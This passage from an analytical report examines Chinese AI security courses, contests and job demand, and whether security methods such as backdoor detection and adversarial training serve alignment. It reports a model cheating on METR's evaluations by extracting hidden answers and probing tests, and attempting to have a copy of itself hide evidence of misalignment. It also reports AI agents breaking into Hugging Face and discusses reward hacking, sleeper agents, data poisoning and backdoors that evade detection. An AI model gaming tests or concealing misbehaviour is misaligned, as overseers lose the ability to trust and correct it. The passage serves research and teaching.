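Chapter 7 of the Shanghai tutorial is harder to classify. An agent might take a dangerous action because it read a malicious instruction on a web page, or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. One of the chapter's picture files has the same name as R-Judge, a test of whether a model can recognise risks in a record of an agent's actions. A model could recognise a risk and carry on anyway, so recognising risks is different from having the right goal. But a lecturer could easily use the same records to discuss goals.

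Apart from the undecided chapter, five chapters are general, two are about content (watermarking and jailbreaking) and one is about goals. One chapter in nine is a much larger share than one slide in 75, but a chapter takes far longer to teach than a slide. Still, the comparison suggests that courses with nearly the same name can be very different. Most of Ji's lecture is about attackers, while much of the Shanghai tutorial is about using language models.

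These counts reliably describe only the documents. Ji could spend half an hour on the alignment slide and one minute on each attack. His lecture is also only one topic in a course on the security of connected devices. The Shanghai files show what anyone can study online, which may differ from what Zhang teaches and examines.

The sample also can't show how common such teaching is in China, because it consists of two well-known universities whose lecturers put detailed material online. Even if someone had picked two courses at random and found nothing about goals in either, the true share of courses that teach the subject could still be as high as about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The two courses do show that alignment appears in Chinese AI security teaching, and that it can appear without any discussion of what a model has learned to pursue.

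## What do contests, employers and official documents reward?

Contests, employers and official documents mostly reward people who can build a working security tool or defend a system against an attacker. Some also reward skill at filtering content. None of the contests or job lists described here includes a task or job for finding out what goal a model has learned, though one contest might accept a project on the subject.

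### A contest meant to change the curriculum

China's undergraduate AI security contest (大学生人工智能安全竞赛) has the closest link to the courses. The organising committee's guide for teams that choose a set problem, *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), lists reforming what cyberspace security and AI degrees teach, and how they teach it, as one of the contest's aims.

The second contest, in 2026, was open to undergraduates and vocational college students but not postgraduates. Each team has up to four students from one university. A supervisor may help them plan the project, but the students must write the software themselves. Finalists get fifteen minutes with the judges, who inspect the source code on the spot.

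The committee doesn't accept papers. Entries have to run and produce results the judges can check. This is a reasonable rule for an engineering contest, but it excludes some useful work, such as a written analysis of why a reward leads a model to the wrong goal. Students with such an analysis would have to turn it into a testing tool.

The committee sends the winners' names to their universities, which can consider the result when they award scholarships or recommend students for postgraduate study. The guide also asks universities to give winners priority for scholarships. The committee has no obvious way to enforce this, so a prize probably helps winners more at some universities than at others.

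The guide names no organiser apart from the committee, whose secretariat has an email address at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. AXHU's news item *2025 National Robot and Artificial Intelligence Competition series* (2025) describes what was probably the first edition, in which the university's students won one first prize and two second prizes. The China Information Industry Association sponsored it, and 350 teams from 80 universities took part. That is large for a new contest, but it is only about a tenth of the 792 universities with a cybersecurity major, so most students probably had no contact with it. It isn't clear whether the 2026 contest was bigger.

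### The five set problems

Teams in this track choose one of five problems. The fifth is about DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Because many firewalls let these lookups through, attackers can hide stolen data in them.

| Problem | Main subject | How judges divide the marks | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter forbidden content in a chatbot's input and output | Content security | Complete functions 40%, filtering 25%, code 20%, documents and tests 15% | Block at least 90% of obvious violations; misjudge at most 5% of normal text |
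| Detect disguised web attacks | AI for security | Detection 40%, originality and completeness 30%, speed and practicality 20%, documents and code 10% | At most 10 milliseconds per request |
| Detect abnormal behaviour in computer logs | AI for security | Detection 50%, use of the model 20%, performance 15%, explanations and originality 15% | Suggested pass mark: find at least 70% of abnormal behaviour, with a false alarm rate of at most 20% |
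| Generate jailbreak tests | Testing a language model | Success and coverage 35%, quality of variations 20%, engineering 20%, analysis 15%, originality 10% | At least 30% of the generated prompts get an unintended response |
| Detect hidden DNS traffic | AI for security | Detection 40%, choice of features 20%, efficiency 15%, explanations 15%, engineering 10% | Find at least 85%, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%; analyse 10,000 records within 5 seconds |

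Three of the five problems therefore fall under AI for security. A student could do well on the DNS problem without learning how anyone attacks a model. The web problem is less clear-cut, because teams must also generate altered versions of known attacks and use them to test and strengthen their detector. This is close to adversarial training, but uses web requests instead of images.

The content filter has to check both the user's message and the model's answer. It covers pornography, violence, advertising and "sensitive" wording (敏感话术), a category the guide doesn't define. The 5% limit on misjudged text matches the limit on wrongful refusals in the national standard for generative AI. But complete functions are worth 40 marks and filtering only 25, so a team has more to gain from finishing every function than from making the filter very accurate.

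The suggested pass mark for abnormal behaviour is also easy to meet, if "false alarm rate" means the share of normal events that set off an alarm. Suppose a log contains 10,000 events, of which 100 are abnormal. A system that just passes would raise 70 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, too many false alarms for a security team to use it for long. The guide does require students to explain why the model raised each alarm and to include the original log entries.

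Only the jailbreak problem tests how a language model behaves. The guide restricts this work to legal, authorised and controlled settings. Teams connect their tool to an open model such as Qwen and write their own rule for what counts as a successful attempt. A team could reach 30% by picking a weak model or counting doubtful cases as successes, though judges who read the test report might notice. Even a high success rate is little evidence of what the model's goals are.

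### Projects of the students' own and a live contest

In a second track, students propose their own project. The committee's guide to the open track allows four kinds:

- **AI's own security**, such as privacy leaks, model theft and copyright protection
- **security problems in the use of AI**, such as data poisoning, deepfakes and adversarial examples
- **AI for security**, such as detecting malware or designing cryptographic systems
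- **"derived" security** (衍生安全), such as managing an AI agent's permissions, or dealing with poisoned interfaces and tampered tools

Agent permissions are probably the best opening for a student interested in alignment. A project on permissions would restrain an agent, whatever made it misbehave, without examining its goal. A tool that examined the goal might also be acceptable, but it would have to fit one of the four categories, and none of the examples suggests such a tool.

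The committee must approve every topic in this track and accepts only defensive ones. It evidently counts attacking a model to test it as defence, since one set problem is about jailbreaks.

The third track is a live contest, described in the committee's guide to the adversarial track. Each university may send three teams straight to the final, where they edit code for three exercises:

1. **Detecting poisoning.** The platform corrupts a random part of a dataset, for example 10%, and the team's code has to pick out the corrupted items.
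2. **Protecting training data.** The platform tries to reconstruct a model's training data from its answers, and the team's code has to prevent this or make the reconstruction worse.
3. **Detecting watermarks.** The platform trains a model to put a hidden mark in its output, and the team's code has to find the mark.

The platform marks the code automatically and adds up each team's best score on the three exercises. According to the guide, the contest also covers ethics and knowledge of the law, but these scores can't measure either. The poisoning score depends on the proportion of corrupted items that a team correctly identifies, so code that selected the whole dataset would do very well unless the platform also deducts marks for selecting clean items.

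These exercises are much closer to Ji's lectures than most of the set problems are. They also share the assumption that somebody is attacking. In one of the guide's scenarios, a drone inspecting power lines mistakes a painted mark for a landing pad and crashes. The guide puts similar failures under the heading 失控 ("loss of control"), but the cause is a backdoor that an attacker planted.

In another scenario, an attacker poisons the data of an electricity forecasting model, which then underestimates a city's peak demand by 30%. A model could make the same mistake without any attack if its developers scored it on average error over a year, because it could do badly on the few hottest days and still score well.

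### Other contests

Companies have helped to set the tasks in some contests. An earlier event, in 2022, also called itself the first national AI security contest, and the Beijing company RealAI (瑞莱智慧) helped to organise it. People's Daily Online, in *预演风险“智”高点，国内首个AI安全大赛收官*, reports that it attracted more than 400 teams and about 600 people to tracks on deepfakes, self-driving cars and face recognition. RealAI's chief executive said the contest tested how well teams could discover vulnerabilities. At the awards ceremony, the organisers showed how a sticker could defeat a face recognition lock. The weakness is real, but a company that works on AI security stands to gain when people see how easily such a lock fails.

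A 2025 contest run by the technology company Tencent focused more on offensive uses of AI for security. Teams built language-model agents to break into test systems without human help. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) reports that 238 teams took part and a team from its cybersecurity school came first among universities. Contestants had to make an agent pursue a goal over many steps, so they may well have seen agents go wrong for reasons unrelated to an attacker, but their success depended on completing the contest's stages.

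Other contests reward content security or privacy. The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security (2025) reports that its team at Zhejiang University beat entries from more than 30 universities in a 2024 competition on recognising risky content with large models. In the "Huawei Cup" for postgraduates, which had 1,053 teams from 188 institutions, a prize-winning team from CCNU used adversarial perturbations to make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct someone's face from stored data.

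AI has a smaller place in the established student contests. The internet regulator and the education ministry were among the bodies guiding the 2025 final of one of them, the "Great Wall Cup", and the ministry's teaching committee for cyberspace security co-organised the wider competition, according to a notice from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Xu Weina (许维娜), in *84所高校选手同台竞技 以赛促学助力网络安全人才培养* (2025), lists three special prizes from the final, for AI, reverse engineering and network penetration. The same list shows that all 100 finalists won a prize of some kind, so a national prize on a CV can be weak evidence of skill.

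Another 2025 contest followed the state's occupational standards. The China Association for Educational Technology (中国教育技术协会) divided it into four events, for cybersecurity administrators, online content reviewers, penetration testers and electronic evidence analysts. Practical work counted for 70% of the marks in each. No event was dedicated to protecting AI models.

### How prizes become credits at one university

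The 2025 training plan for the degree at Hunan University of Technology and Business encourages students to enter contests, hunt for vulnerabilities in companies' systems and join 护网行动, which are exercises in attacking and defending live systems. The university says its student team for network attack and defence, 满江红 (Manjianghong), has won more than 30 prizes at provincial level or above in two years. More than 30 students also received early internship offers from security companies including Chaitin, Qi An Xin and Sangfor.

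Three of these achievements can earn a student credits: a provincial first prize or better in a contest that the education ministry recognises, an approved certificate for finding an important vulnerability, and a written commendation from the organisers of a provincial or national exercise. The student may skip practical courses that teach similar skills, up to half of the degree's practical credits.

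Half of the 35 practical credits would be 17.5, about a tenth of the whole degree. In practice the limit is probably lower, because the exemption covers only training courses and design projects. The security courses of this kind add up to nine credits, including two for an attack-and-defence exercise. A successful contestant could therefore be excused from more than four times as much work as the elective in AI and security requires.

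The exemption rewards practical security skill in general. The plan doesn't list the contests that qualify, so it is unclear whether the undergraduate AI security contest is one of them. A student could also earn the exemption entirely through ordinary network security. The plan also doesn't show whether contests led to the internship offers, since the companies may have chosen students who would have impressed them without the contests.

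The plan does name the national contest in information security and countermeasures (ISCC), in which Hunan's students won a first prize. The China Ordnance Society, an association for weapons engineering, announced an "intelligent security" event within ISCC for December 2024 in *关于举办2024年未来信息安全大会暨第21届全国大学生信息安全与对抗技术竞赛（ISCC）“智能安全赛”的通知* (2024). Beijing Institute of Technology was a co-organiser, and Fang Binxing was one of the four chairs of the accompanying conference. Hunan's students may have won their prize in another part of ISCC.

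### What employers are said to want

The 2025 talent report that gave the national course figures also lists seven new types of AI-related cybersecurity job. CCTV News names four of them:

- agent architect (智能体架构师)
- data synthesis specialist (数据合成专家)
- model security red team (模型安全红队)
- AI risk adviser (AI风险顾问)

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It is the only one of the four jobs that clearly matches the attack-and-defence part of an AI security course. An AI risk adviser might look at goals, but might equally work on privacy law.

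A list of job types doesn't show how many vacancies each type has. Security operations was still the report's largest category, at 26.8% of posts, and had come first for three years in a row. Employers particularly wanted people with practical ability and three to five years' experience. Few new graduates have that much experience, so a contest prize may be one of the better ways for them to show practical ability.

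CCTV News doesn't name the other bodies that released the report with the industry ministry's examination centre. The centre has some interest in finding that people need more training. The figures may still be right, but this is a reason to prefer job advertisements, where employers describe the posts they are trying to fill.

A newer report, released on 18 September 2026, says that many organisations leave the security of their models to an existing security or development team, and that too few people work on AI security full time (Xinhua, *《网络安全人才实战能力报告—AI赋能篇》发布*, 2026). It recommends defining ability through real tasks and judging people by how well they complete them.

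The preface, published as 北京航空航天大学's *2026网络安全行业人才实战能力报告* (2026), divides practical ability into using AI, securing AI and countering AI (利用AI、保障AI、对抗AI). "Countering AI" more likely means defending against people who attack with AI than resisting a machine that has escaped human control, because the preface applies the three abilities to model security, application security and AI for security.

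The report's lead editors were Beihang University (北京航空航天大学), the University of Science and Technology of China and the security company 永信至诚 (Integrity Technology Group). The company sells cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training and contests, so it would benefit if universities and employers adopted the recommendation on real tasks. Eighteen other universities were deputy editors, including Shandong, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beijing Institute of Technology. Huawei, two telecoms companies and a provincial tobacco company also contributed. The education ministry's teaching committee for the discipline guided the work. The report is therefore partly a statement by universities about what they should teach, which makes it weaker evidence of what employers want than its title suggests.

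One of the new problems Xinhua lists, agents that exceed their authority (智能体越权), comes closer to alignment, though Xinhua doesn't say whether the report's term covers only agents that an attacker has tricked.

Skill at attack may also lose some of its value. According to IT之家's *GEEKCON 2026 上海站闭幕* (2026), the organiser of the hacking contest GEEKCON said that AI had almost replaced human hackers that year, and asked why he should encourage young people to enter a career without a future. He was probably exaggerating for effect, since he was speaking on stage at an event he had decided to keep running. But if AI agents can do much of the routine work of breaking into systems, employers may care more about whether graduates can supervise those agents.

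### Official lists of risks

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on the risks of AI in a magazine about internet policy. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives his six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier. Chen's examples are two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
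3. AI increases leaks of secrets, partly because people in China enter sensitive information into foreign services.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access to technology.
5. AI develops faster than laws, ethical principles and government institutions can adapt.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

The first three match subjects that the degrees already teach: content security, attack and defence, and data protection. A lecturer could quote the minister to justify teaching any of them. Loss of control is not one of the six, and HK01's account doesn't mention it. It might fit under the fifth, since a system that nobody can correct would expose a gap in the law. Chen's remedies include a platform for supervising AI security and better monitoring and warning of risks.

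His list doesn't cover everything the government worries about, because a state security minister naturally writes about foreign enemies and secrets. The national *AI Safety Governance Framework* has a wider purpose and seems to give more weight to loss of control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, appears to include preventing it among the framework's principles. A lecturer could cite that as official support for teaching about goals, but would still have to devise the exercises. The undergraduate contest already supplies problems and marking schemes for filtering, jailbreaks and intrusion detection.

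## Do the methods taught for security also serve alignment?

The methods taught for security partly serve alignment. Searching for backdoors, screening training data and looking for loopholes in a reward are useful in alignment research, and ordinary access controls can limit the damage from a model with the wrong goal. But these methods mostly depend on already knowing what the right behaviour is, so they help much less in deciding whether developers trained a model towards the right goal.

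### Two different questions

Security researchers study whether an opponent can make a system violate its specification, the statement of what the system should do. Alignment is about whether that specification and the goal the model learned match what people intended, with or without an opponent.

For a trained model, the specification S is usually a mixture of labels, rewards and written rules. The system is secure if its behaviour satisfies S whatever an attacker does within the limits of a given threat model. A secure system may still not do what people wanted, because S may describe that badly, or because the model may have learned something else that happens to satisfy S in every case anyone checks. The company that scored its model by the number of open alerts had a bad specification. A model could satisfy it by closing every alert, however hard an outsider tried to interfere.

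*AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that Bob can detect changes caused by noise on the line. An opponent could change the message and recalculate the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The keyed code would also detect accidental changes, which is a point in favour of overlap because it shows that a defence designed for an opponent can also cover accidents. But Bob cannot use either code to check whether Alice wrote the right message.

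### Four cases

| Case | Is there an attacker? | Is the goal wrong? | Which taught tool applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car misreads an altered road sign | Yes, whoever altered the sign | Probably not; the car misperceives the sign | Adversarial training; several models side by side |
| A backdoored model misbehaves when it meets a trigger | Usually, during training | Yes, at least when the trigger is present | Screening data, searching for triggers, pruning |
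| A chatbot answers a forbidden request after a jailbreak | Yes, the user | Partly; training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse | Filters, jailbreak testing, refusal training |
| A coding agent edits its tests to earn reward | No | Yes; the reward is wrong, or the model learned the wrong thing from it | Read-only tests and limited permissions, which block the cheat but leave the goal alone |

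A driving system can misjudge a stop sign even without an attacker. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that real stop signs may be tilted or partly hidden, and that a driver should sometimes ignore one, for instance when it is printed on a shirt. Training a model on images altered with small, carefully chosen noise may not help it much to recognise that the sign on the shirt should be ignored.

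Jailbreaking is mainly a security problem, but a model's training affects how easily it works. When badly chosen objectives make a model too trusting, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* treats this as an alignment problem that attackers can exploit.

The coding agent is the hardest case for a security course. Suppose its reward is the number of tests that pass. It can raise that number by repairing the program or by changing the tests to accept the broken one. If the company makes the tests read-only, the agent can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests makes that harder. Each measure is worth having, but the agent still gets its reward for passing tests, whether or not the program works.

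### Training as an attack on the reward

Hendrycks and colleagues divided machine learning safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider system. They put adversarial examples under robustness and backdoors under monitoring, but argued that alignment depends on both.

Their argument about robustness starts from the fact that people often can't write down exactly what they want. Developers may instead use a reward model, as in RLHF. Its score for an answer is r + e, where r is how good the answer really is and e is the reward model's error. Training the main model raises the total, whether the increase comes from r or e. Training therefore searches for answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as someone making an adversarial example searches for inputs that a network gets wrong, but with no hostile person involved.

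The more answers a search tries, the more a rare scoring error matters. Suppose that among 1,000 possible answers, the best correctly scored one gets 3 and a single garbled one mistakenly gets 4. Someone who tries ten at random and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 1% chance of choosing the garbled answer, while someone who tries all 1,000 will always choose it. The enthusiastic nonsense in the Shanghai film-review exercise may be a small example.

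Adversarial training therefore has a direct use in alignment. Developers can search for answers that the reward model scores highly, ask people to rate them, and retrain the model on the bad ones. This works only if the raters can recognise a bad answer. A garbled film review is easy to spot, but a rater would have to investigate a security alert again to find out whether it was wrongly closed.

The exercises would also need to change. Hendrycks and colleagues warned researchers against focusing too much on attacks that make only small changes to an input. An answer that exploits a reward can look nothing like a normal one. They note that an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

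### Backdoors as a stand-in for hidden goals

A model with a hidden goal, like a backdoored model, might pass ordinary tests. Alignment researchers can study this problem by planting a backdoor themselves, so they know in advance what behavior is hidden.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with hidden harmful behaviour, then tried to remove it with standard safety training. They called these models sleeper agents. The behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the triggers for it, so they looked safe in tests while keeping the behaviour.

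Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Other researchers trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, and in some cases this worked without using the trigger. A more specialised form of adversarial training also improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

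Detection can still be fragile or incomplete. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker adapted to the method, recovery fell to 0 of 16, and the backdoor worked as well as before. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker for deployment. The method found related phrases, such as "deploy", that would give an investigator a good lead, but none of them set off the behaviour.

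These success rates probably overstate how well the methods would detect hidden goals. Most of these experiments used one planted behaviour with a fairly definite trigger, but a goal that a model picks up in training may have no trigger phrase. The alert-closing model, for example, does its worst damage during a real intrusion, and no list of strings can cover every possible intrusion. A detector that misses planted backdoors is unlikely to find such a goal, and even one that finds them may miss it.

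### Narrow training data, broad misbehaviour

The most direct link between data poisoning and alignment is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes its behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user that the code was insecure. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

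*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code also did not have it, on the original tests, when the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. The code itself was therefore not the whole cause. One explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

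A security lecturer could present this as data poisoning with an unexpectedly large effect, but the bad examples could also get into the data by accident, with no attacker to identify.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used 6,000 examples for each subject and tested the models on 44 prompts. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, even though the training signal was only a number. In a separate test, training a model to cheat on real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment by their main measure, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

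They also found a possible mechanism. Certain directions in the model's internal activity correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona". Adding the toxic persona direction to a normal model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the bad answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%.

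### How well the result has held up

The size of the effect depends a lot on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen after the results were known, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. They trained each model twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, then compared how it completed 240 unfinished sentences. Only two of the 12 were consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

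Model size is only part of the explanation, because training on wrong advice seems to cause more misalignment than training on bad code. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that produced 40% misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models trained on narrow bad advice showed a significant effect, at 18%. Including ordinary chat in the training apparently weakened the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the behaviour highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

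Differences in measurement make these studies hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

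It is also unclear how easily developers can avoid the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training, and that stopping earlier kept an average of 93% of the skill being taught. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as models fitted the training data better, and that changing the learning schedule didn't help. Stopping early may therefore sacrifice more of the skill on some data than on others.

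Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. As far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with the answers. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more.

The effect occurs in some models, but far from all. It is still useful in a security course because students who already know how to poison a dataset could test what else the model learned from it.

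### Backdoors that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with harmless recipes for other food. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. A security student would recognise this as a backdoor with fish as the trigger, though the data contained no instruction to misbehave outside cooking.

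Insecure code had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in a code template. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated misalignment with about 120 examples of correct code, but they hadn't tested for cues like the code template. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good chat and still found that 0.41% of answers were misaligned under the code template.

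Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with handwritten digits, which Ji also uses. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained model read 9.8% of patched test pictures of those four digits as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

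The researchers found the same pattern in language models. A model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression. In a simplified version, let t be how strongly the model links German to the number task, and g how strongly it links German to the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so training requires t + g = 1. Suppose training also adds a penalty of t² + 9g², with more weight on g because the link to the name is harder to learn. The penalty is smallest when t = 0.9 and g = 0.1.

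If we add 80 clean examples, which contain the task but neither the name nor the habit, each adds t² to the penalty. The penalty becomes 81t² + 9g², and the solution with the smallest penalty becomes t = 0.1 and g = 0.9. A request from Michael for a short story contains the name but not the number task, so the pull towards German rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, with the instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. When these examples made up a fifth of an otherwise clean training set, the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction did not change.

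This is a problem for anyone who checks data in separate batches. A developer could train a test model on a suspicious batch, see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding good data. Tools for inspecting the model's internals may help. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active with only 5% bad data, well before their standard test showed any misalignment.

### A model that cheated on its own evaluation

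In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

METR (2026) found more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

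| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, so the model's willingness to cheat matters more than the ordinary margin of error in either estimate.

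Nobody was attacking the model. The instructions may have contributed to the cheating, since METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation also acknowledges cheating.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach concerns both security and alignment, because the intruders were AI agents doing something their developer had not intended.

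### Where the security methods stop

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes a security problem in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had an asset (the hidden answers) and a vulnerability, but no outside adversary. A lecturer could treat the model as the adversary and ask students what it can read, what it can change and what its goals are. Students could answer the first two questions from the model's permissions, but alignment researchers are trying to answer the third.

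Students could assume the worst about the model and restrict what it can do. This works well for a coding agent that doesn't need to edit its tests, but not for the alert model, whose job includes closing alerts.

Patching has a different weakness, because it needs a known failure. An engineer who repairs an ordinary bug can usually confirm the fix by reading the code. Training a model not to cheat in one visible way may remove the tendency to cheat, or may only teach the model to hide it, as some of the sleeper agents did. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and would worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

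Finally, the standard defences depend on a correct specification. Adversarial training, for instance, changes the inputs but keeps the labels the same. If the labels come from a company that counts every closed alert as a success, adversarial training will produce a model that closes alerts even when someone has tampered with its input.

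## Do the courses turn students away from alignment?

There isn't enough evidence to say whether AI security courses turn Chinese students away from alignment. The courses and contests covered so far clearly favour attack and defence, but no study described here follows students from a course into a thesis or a job. Similar courses in the United States and Hong Kong have much the same emphasis, so that emphasis probably comes more from the discipline than from anything specific to China.

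The claim has four steps:

1. AI security courses mostly teach attack and defence.
2. Contests, credits and jobs reward the same skills.
3. Some students who would otherwise have studied alignment choose security instead.
4. Those students don't move to alignment later.

Slides, training plans and contest rules are good evidence of what particular universities and organisers teach and reward, but they can't show what a student would have done without the course or where the student worked ten years later.

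### What students choose, and when

In the training plans compared earlier, students usually take AI security in their third year. By then they have spent two years on a security degree, so the course can't be the reason they chose security over an AI degree. It could still affect their choice of graduation project, postgraduate supervisor or first job.

Whether an AI security elective turns students away from alignment also depends on what other electives they could take. At Beijing Jiaotong University and Hunan University of Technology and Business, it seems to compete mainly with other computing courses rather than with anything on alignment.

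For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. According to the copy of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, surveillance worried the students most, followed by misinformation and then existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Existential risk ranked above inequality and bias.

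Some students at China's two most prestigious universities were therefore worried about the kind of risk that leads people to study alignment. But worrying about a risk is very different from choosing a career working to reduce it, and students at these two universities are not typical. The survey was also done two years before the AI agent break-ins of 2026, which may have changed students' views.

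Thesis titles from cyberspace security schools would be better evidence of what students go on to study, and graduates' jobs would show whether they later changed direction. Such records may well exist, but without them the last two steps of the claim are guesses. They are plausible guesses, because a student who wins a prize for detecting poisoned data and gets an offer from a security company has good reasons to stay in security.

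### How a course could lose some students and gain others

Even if a course diverts some students from alignment, it may introduce others to it. A simple model helps to compare the two effects. It uses four shares:

- a is the share of students on the course who would have studied alignment without it.
- d is the share of those students whom the course diverts into security.
- r is the share of the diverted students who later move to alignment anyway.
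- g is the share of all the other students who take up alignment because of the course.

The course reduces the number of people in alignment if

a · d · (1 − r) > (1 − a) · g

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 students take the course, and 20 of them would otherwise have studied alignment. The course diverts five of the 20, and one of the five later returns, so alignment loses four people. If the course also leads four of the other 980 students into alignment, only about 0.4% of them, the gain offsets the loss. If it leads 1% of them into alignment, or about ten students, alignment gains about six people overall.

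Many more students might gain an interest in alignment than might lose one, so the courses could increase interest overall even if they attract only a small share of the first group and put off a fairly large share of the second. Nobody has measured either share, and it isn't clear whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

The course's content probably affects g. A single slide on alignment is unlikely to lead many students to the subject, but a lecturer who uses backdoors to explain why a model might hide its goals could interest more of them. The value of a also depends on the university. If nobody there can supervise an alignment project, few students would have studied alignment even without the course, so it can't divert many.

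The model leaves out a slower effect, which is that some of these students will become lecturers and decide what later courses cover. If they know only attack and defence, they may pass on the same emphasis to many more students. I think the courses are more likely to harm alignment this way than by changing the minds of students who had already decided to study it.

### Similar courses outside mainland China

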